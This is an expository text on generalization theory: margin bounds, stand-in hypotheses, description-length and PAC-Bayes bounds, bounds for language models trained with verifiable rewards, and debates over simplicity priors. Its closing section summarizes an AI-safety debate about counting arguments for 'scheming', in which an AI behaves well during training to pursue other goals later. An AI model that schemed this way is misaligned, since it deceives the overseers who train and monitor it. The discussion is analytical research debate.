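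| Classifier | Classification margin | Share of the maximum | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the signal | 1 | 45% | 0 |
| Uses only memorized noise | 2 | 89% | 50% |
| Best combination of the two | 2.24 | 100% | about 3 in 10 million |
| The same combination with the signal reversed | 1.34 | 60% | almost 100% |

A classifier can ignore the signal and still reach 89% of the maximum margin. Only a margin close to the maximum guarantees that the signal weight is positive and large enough to outweigh the noise on fresh examples. Glasgow and colleagues prove that every classifier with a margin close enough to the maximum generalizes in this problem, provided the noise is small enough and there are enough coordinates per example.

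Ordinary margin bounds can't capture this, because they fall smoothly as the classification margin rises. For example, a bound proportional to one over the margin squared must be about 100% for the reversed classifier, whose margin is 60% of the maximum. The bound for the best classifier is then at least 0.6², or 36%, although that classifier is almost never wrong.

Glasgow and colleagues proved a similar result for a two-layer network on a problem that no linear classifier can solve, in a range where one-sided uniform convergence fails. This range disappears for ordinary ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so the theorem uses slightly steeper units. It also assumes that training ends close to the maximum margin, which may not happen when gradient descent trains a nonlinear network.

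### A simpler stand-in

In the first example, uniform convergence failed only because the classifier memorized noise. Setting the noise weights to zero leaves a single-weight classifier that is the same for every sample and makes no mistakes, so uniform convergence over it is trivial. Nagarajan and Kolter pointed this out, but objected that a bound for the simplified classifier doesn't explain why the original one generalizes.

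Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, make the connection between the two explicit. For a trained hypothesis h and any stand-in q,

L(h) − L̂(h) = [L(h) − L(q)] + [L(q) − L̂(q)] + [L̂(q) − L̂(h)].

Only the middle bracket needs uniform convergence, over the class of possible stand-ins. In the first example, the three brackets are 0.003%, 0 and 0. For regression, Negrea and colleagues use the shortest exact fit to the noise-free training labels as the stand-in. Its training error on the noisy labels is about σ², so the last bracket is also about σ². The other two brackets shrink to zero as n grows, under suitable conditions on the inputs, so the three add up to the correct gap of σ².

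This does not refute the 2019 theorem, and Negrea and colleagues proved a similar two-sided failure for the original predictor in regression. They describe their method as dividing the explanation into a part that uniform convergence supplies and a part that it doesn't. The first bracket may well be the difficult part, and it has to be calculated by other means. Their stand-in for regression also requires knowing the noiseless labels.

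*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) turns this idea into a bound that a learner can compute. Whenever a network f is wrong about an example, either the stand-in h is also wrong or the two give different answers. So the true error of f is at most the true error of h plus the probability that they disagree. A learner can estimate that probability from unlabeled examples that neither model trained on. If h is simple enough to have a good bound of its own, this gives a bound for f, however complicated f is.

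They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and the larger ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and compared several bounds at 99% confidence. Random guessing gives an error of 90% on both datasets.

| Bound on the network's true error | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the size of the weights | 314 million % | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| Based on dividing up the input space | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Stand-in trained on a random part of the data | 1.8% | 17.4% |
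| Compressed stand-in | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Stand-in with random weights (PAC-Bayes) | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Measured test error, for comparison | 0.5% | 5.8% |

The first row shows that the kind of bound that Nagarajan and Kolter criticized is still useless for ordinary networks seven years later. The best stand-in gets its result by leaving part of the training set unused. That part serves as a test set, so the stand-in's complexity doesn't enter the bound.

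The method works best when the stand-in is both simple and similar to the network. On MNIST, the compressed stand-in's own error bound is 2.5%, and its disagreement with the network adds one point. On CIFAR-10, the stand-in's bound is 20.2%, and the disagreement adds another 15 points, more than twice the network's measured test error.

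## Giving each hypothesis its own weight in advance

Some of the stand-ins in the last section had useful bounds of their own because they had short descriptions. We can see why a short description helps by repeating the finite-class proof but giving the hypotheses unequal shares of the failure probability, as Langford and Blum did for their microchoice bounds.

### Unequal shares

Before seeing the data, the learner gives each hypothesis h a prior weight P(h). The weights must add up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

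L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ sqrt((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

**Proof.**

1. Give h the share δP(h), and let t(h) be the margin for which exp(−2n·t(h)²) = δP(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error of h exceeds its training error by t(h) or more with probability at most δP(h).
2. By the union bound, the probability that this happens to any hypothesis is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ.
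3. Solving the equation for t(h) gives the bound.

If every weight is 1/|H|, then ln(1/P(h)) is ln|H| for every h, and the finite-class bound comes back. (It has ln(1/δ) where the earlier theorem had ln(2/δ), because this version limits the gap on one side only.)

Suppose the newcomer has 1,000 rules and has tasted 1,000 papayas. With equal weights, the margin at 95% confidence is 7.0 points for every rule. Suppose instead that the newcomer suspected from the start that soft papayas are tasty, gave that rule a weight of 1/2 and divided the other half equally among the remaining 999. The favourite's margin falls to 4.3 points, and the margin of the others rises to 7.3. A wrong hunch therefore widens the other margins only slightly, because the margin depends on the weight only through its logarithm. Not every rule can be favoured, though, because the weights add up to at most 1, so at most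 k hypotheses can have a weight of 1/k or more.

With separate weights, the class can be infinite. If the newcomer numbers an endless list of rules 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives rule k the weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the weights add up to 1. After 1,000 papayas, the millionth rule has a margin of 12.4 points, compared with 9.2 if the list had stopped there with equal weights. The list could even contain every computer program. That class has infinite VC dimension, so uniform convergence fails for it, but the weighted bound still holds. The learner no longer has a single margin for the whole class, and at any sample size, rules far enough down the list have margins too wide to be useful.

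When hypotheses have different margins, the one with the lowest training error may not have the best guarantee. *Structural risk minimization* means choosing the hypothesis with the lowest sum of training error and margin.

### Weights from file sizes

A learner can't assign weights to 2^32,000,000 networks one at a time, but it can use a code to set them all. Before seeing the data, the learner fixes a code that gives each hypothesis a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. A hypothesis with a string of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the probability that a sequence of fair coin tosses begins with that string. The sequence can begin with at most one of the strings, so the weights add up to at most 1.

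With these weights, ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 times the number of bits in the description of h. The finite-class bound uses log₂|H| bits for every hypothesis, whereas this bound uses the description length of the hypothesis the algorithm returns.

An ordinary computer file doesn't mark its own end, so Wilson adds about 2 ln C to the logarithm for a file of C bits. One can then train a network by any method, measure its training error, store it in as small a file as possible, and put the file's size into the formula.

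Take a network that fits into 2 kilobytes, or 16,000 bits, and that someone trained on 50,000 examples. At 95% confidence, its margin is

sqrt((11,090 + 19 + 3) / 100,000) ≈ 0.33.

The gap is at most about 33 percentage points. With the same number of examples, counting all parameter settings of a network with a million parameters gave a bound of 14.9, or 1,490 points. Storing those parameters in full takes 4 megabytes, 2,000 times as much as the small file, so the small file's bound is about 45 times smaller, the square root of 2,000. If the small network also fits its training labels perfectly, the kind of bound that shrinks faster with more examples limits its true error to 22%.

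At this sample size, the bound reaches 100 points for a file of about 18 kilobytes. Almost no setting of a million parameters has such a short description, so the bound is useless for nearly every network in the class. It helps only if training returns one of the few networks with a short enough description.

By the same counting as for coin-toss labels, the probability that any hypothesis with a description of 20 kilobytes or less fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes is below 10^(−1,800). A network that memorizes the labels therefore almost certainly needs a longer description, for which the bound exceeds 100 percentage points. The random-label argument doesn't apply to the weighted bound, because the bound's value depends on the returned network, which depends on the labels.

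The learner must fix the code before seeing the sample. Otherwise the learner could train a model, invent a code that represents that model with the single bit "1", and claim a small margin. For the 200 students and their birthdays, with 100 draws, this would give a margin of 13.6 points. But a list that fits the draws perfectly and guesses the other birthdays has a true error of about 30%, which is well outside that margin.

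### Averaging over many networks

*PAC-Bayes* bounds avoid some of the union bound's overcounting of nearly identical networks. The learner again fixes prior weights P, but after training returns a distribution Q over hypotheses and draws from it to make predictions. The bound limits the average true error of the draws. Apart from a slightly larger logarithmic term, it replaces ln(1/P(h)) with

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln(Q(h)/P(h)),

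which measures how far Q has moved from P. If Q puts everything on one hypothesis, this is ln(1/P(h)) again. If P is equal on all of H and Q is equal on K hypotheses that fit the sample, it is ln|H| − ln K, the same expression as in the bound for choosing at random among the fits.

Suppose that 4,000 of the 16,000 bits in the small file could take any value without changing the training error. If the learner draws those bits at random, they no longer count toward the bound, and the margin falls from 33 points to 29. The guarantee then covers the average error over the draws, not the error of any one network. Wilson points out that if Q, the distribution of the draws, puts all its probability on a single network, the guarantee applies to that network.

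A hypothesis's weight can also come from the network architecture. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) defines the weight of a function as the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes it. Let P(S) be the probability that such a network fits the whole sample S of n examples. A PAC-Bayes bound then limits the true error to roughly ln(1/P(S))/n. If one random network in 2^1,000 fits 10,000 examples, the bound is about 7%. P(S) is the marginal likelihood that Wilson and Izmailov estimated on real and random labels.

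### Which omissions the weights repair

The theorem still holds for every distribution and every training procedure, and the learner can write down all the margins before collecting any data. But the margins now differ between hypotheses, so which one applies depends on the training procedure and the sample.

The weights therefore partly account for the learning algorithm, which the finite-class bound ignores. That bound gave the same margin to both ERM rules on the million points. Suppose the learner now gives half of the weight to the hypothesis that always answers "*" and spreads the rest over the other sets. After 1,000 examples, the good rule, which returns that hypothesis, gets a bound of 0.4% on its true error. The bad rule returns a set that encodes its whole sample, and its bound is above 100%, which is appropriate because its true error is 99.9%.

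The bound depends on the data distribution and the sample only through the training error and the returned hypothesis. So it is the same on the newcomer's two islands, where the 999 imperfect rules have either large errors or small ones, if the learner returns the same rule with the same training error. It also doesn't depend on the variance of the losses, though a learner can use the same weights with Bernstein's inequality to get a bound that does. Because the formula uses only the class, the sample and the returned hypothesis, the result of Gastpar and colleagues applies, so no choice of weights can make the bound tight for every algorithm and distribution.

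### Values for real networks

The earliest bound for a neural network that Wilson cites is from 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy obtained a PAC-Bayes error bound below 100% for networks trained on MNIST digits. Their bound was vacuous when the labels were random. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues bounded the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%, with at least 95% confidence. They compressed the parameters into a space of far fewer dimensions and bounded the error of the compressed network.

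Lotfi and colleagues extended the method to language models in 2023 and 2024, which required handling a loss with no upper limit and words that depend on the words before them. In 2025, Finzi and colleagues published bounds for models with billions of parameters. According to Wilson, these bounds also describe the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate a language model's loss to its size and the amount of training text. Wilson adds that the most recent bounds no longer require compressing the model.

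In July 2026, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reported bounds for a common way of improving a language model's reasoning. The model writes answers to a problem, a program checks them (for example by running unit tests), and training makes the correct ones more likely. The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion parameters. Since that model is fixed, only the changes to it need a description, and the work lies in making the changes small:

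1. A "teacher" version learns by reinforcement learning, with a large number of adjustable parameters.
2. A "student" version learns to imitate the teacher. It can change only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 numbers in all.
3. Rounding leaves each of these numbers with one of five values.

The five values themselves take up 80 bits. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten numbers of rounding levels and reported the tightest bound, so they added 4 bits to the description to record which number they had picked. These extra bits keep the bound valid even though they made the choice after seeing the data.

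A language model's answers are partly random, which the basic theorem doesn't cover. Zhu and colleagues draw the random numbers separately from the model, so the answer is a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the model. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the problems and the random numbers in turn. The table gives the margins at 95% confidence, calculated from their formula. Each margin is the gap between the student's measured accuracy and the accuracy the bound guarantees.

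| Task | Training problems | Description of the student | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Writing database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

Every student fits into less than a kilobyte. The guaranteed accuracies are 9 to 51 points above the measured accuracy of the base model, so training must have taught the students something that carries over to new problems of the same kind. The teacher doesn't enter the bound, however many parameters it had. It still helped, since students that learned by reinforcement learning without a teacher had accuracy bounds 15% lower on average.

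The guarantee covers only the student, which keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Bounds for compressed models generally have this weakness. Wilson answers that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals. Where they don't, a bound on the disagreement between the two models, like the one Bazinet and colleagues use, can extend the guarantee to the original model, but the resulting bound is looser.

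The description of the student is short only relative to the base model, Qwen3.5-4B, so the theorem requires that model to be independent of the training problems. Many of the problems come from public collections that are older than the model, which came out in February 2026. If the model's original training included some of them, the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

A held-out test set would give a tighter margin, about 2 percentage points with 4,096 fresh problems, but the weighted bound also connects good performance to a property of the trained model.

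### Did generalization need rethinking?

Wilson concludes from such bounds that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". The claim rests on what the paper calls *soft inductive biases*. A learner can avoid overfitting by preferring some hypotheses to others, without removing any from the class.

The simplest example is a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the degree. On data that lie near a straight line, the fit uses little more than the first two coefficients, and on complicated data it uses the rest as needed. In Wilson's tests on three problems with varying amounts of data, it did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of degree 15. A similar polynomial of degree 150 fits simple data sensibly and can also fit pure noise exactly, a combination that seemed strange in neural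 networks.

For neural networks, the preference seems to come largely from the architecture. Wilson cites experiments in which gradient descent using the whole training set at every step did nearly as well as SGD. In others, "guess and check", which draws parameters at random until a network fits, gave competitive results. If random guessing finds networks that generalize, then the fits that generalize must take up much more of the parameter space than those that don't. Larger networks also tend to compress to smaller files than smaller networks do, so some recent bounds become tighter as parameters are added, while the finite-class bound becomes looser.

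Wilson is right that the mathematics was available. Weighted bounds were in textbooks before the random-label experiment, and they pass the test that Zhang and colleagues proposed. But his "it never did" is too strong. The bound is small only if trained networks have short descriptions, and researchers had to discover empirically that they do, mostly after 2016.

### Why training finds compressible networks

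The weights assigned to the hypotheses need not be related to training. The bound holds for a network trained by any method, though it is loose if the method tends to return hypotheses with low weight. The bound can therefore certify a good network without explaining why training returned one that compresses to a small file. Wilson lists as an open question why larger networks tend towards compressible solutions.

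Mingard and colleagues measured the preference for simple functions in a small case. Their networks had ten layers of 40 units and learned yes/no functions of seven bits, so there are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 functions. They sampled parameters at random 100 million times and found that simple functions are far more probable than complex ones. They counted a function as simple if a standard compression method shortens its list of 128 answers. For one type of network, drawing the random starting parameters from a wider range weakens this preference.

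They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs. With the strong preference, networks predicted the other 64 inputs well when the target function was simple. With the weaker preference, they did much worse. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

Even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. It failed because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. To keep complex functions from dominating, the weight of each function has to fall about as fast as the number of functions rises. In the networks that generalized well, the fall in weight nearly offset the rise in number.

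In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a certain complexity and raised that limit step by step. The random learner's error grew in proportion to the limit, as the finite-class bound does. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed once the limit was above the target's complexity. So the finite-class bound tracked the error of the learner that treats all hypotheses alike, but not that of the biased network. A system with 128 inputs is much simpler than a language model, but the experiment changes the learner's preference among hypotheses while keeping the architecture and data the same, which few others do.

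### Why favour short descriptions?

The theorem holds equally for weights that favour long files, or files whose first million bits encode a poem. With such weights, it would give small margins to other networks, which training would presumably never return, just as it would to the odd cubic class in the modulo-19 example.

One reply is that short descriptions are special because their length depends little on the programming language. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Changing the language changes this length by at most the size of a translator between the two languages. Wilson puts that size at kilobytes, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. But for the 2-kilobyte network, one extra kilobyte raises the margin from 33 points to 41, and sixteen extra kilobytes make the bound vacuous.

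A deeper objection, from Sterkenburg (2026) in *Solomonoff Induction*, is that any set of weights corresponds to some code in which the favoured hypotheses have the shortest descriptions. Every learner therefore prefers simplicity in some sense, so calling a preference simplicity does not justify it. The usual defence of preferring simplicity appeals to a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which predicts by averaging over all computer programs and gives shorter ones more weight. This method eventually predicts well on every pattern that a computer can generate. Sterkenburg argues that it succeeds because it gives every program some positive weight. One can construct the same family of predictors without reference to short descriptions.

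The guarantee for Solomonoff's method also doesn't carry over to real learners. No computer can carry out the method, and any computable approximation fails on some computable pattern. Moreover, any computable learner counts as an approximation to the method if the programming language is chosen suitably. Sterkenburg therefore finds it more useful to study which assumptions a learner makes and for which data they are appropriate. In this view, the results of Mingard's group are a starting point for that work, and their resemblance to Solomonoff's method gives them no extra support.

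Ebtekar and colleagues, who cite this criticism, accept that simplicity is not absolute and replace it with *accessibility*. A program is accessible if it is short for a computer that already has all the information the learner has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can get it with one short command. Ebtekar and colleagues use logarithmic loss, which penalizes a predictor for giving low probability to what happens. They prove that the total loss of Solomonoff's method, run on a computer with the learner's information, exceeds any rival's by at most a constant plus the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the learner lacks. A rival whose code contains next year's sports results will predict them better, but nobody can obtain that code now.

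This is a better answer than an appeal to simplicity because it compares methods that people could use and doesn't need to explain why the world should be simple. It implies only that no accessible method would have done much better, not that the predictions will be good. Sterkenburg's point about real learners still stands. The method is impossible to run, and Ebtekar and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that current AI systems resemble it. For the 2-kilobyte network, the dispute affects whether one should expect short files to go with low training error on the next problem, not whether the bound is true.

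### Counting schemers

A similar dispute has arisen in AI safety over *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. A report by Joe Carlsmith discusses the argument that training will probably produce a schemer because many goals would lead a system to scheme and few would lead it to be honest. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always overfit. A network that adds four-digit numbers has 100 million possible inputs, and nearly all the functions that fit 992 training examples are wrong about the rest, yet networks trained on that many examples do learn to add. Belrose and Pope blame the assumption that every possibility is equally likely. They add that if "simple" means having a short description in an efficient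 code, it is another word for "likely". Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, agreed that counting functions gives the wrong answer but held that one should count the algorithms that networks can implement, or the parameter settings, which nobody yet understands well enough to count. Belrose answered that the right calculation would use the actual distribution of a network's starting parameters, which is no longer counting. On either view, the number of possible schemers is not evidence unless each one is given a weight.
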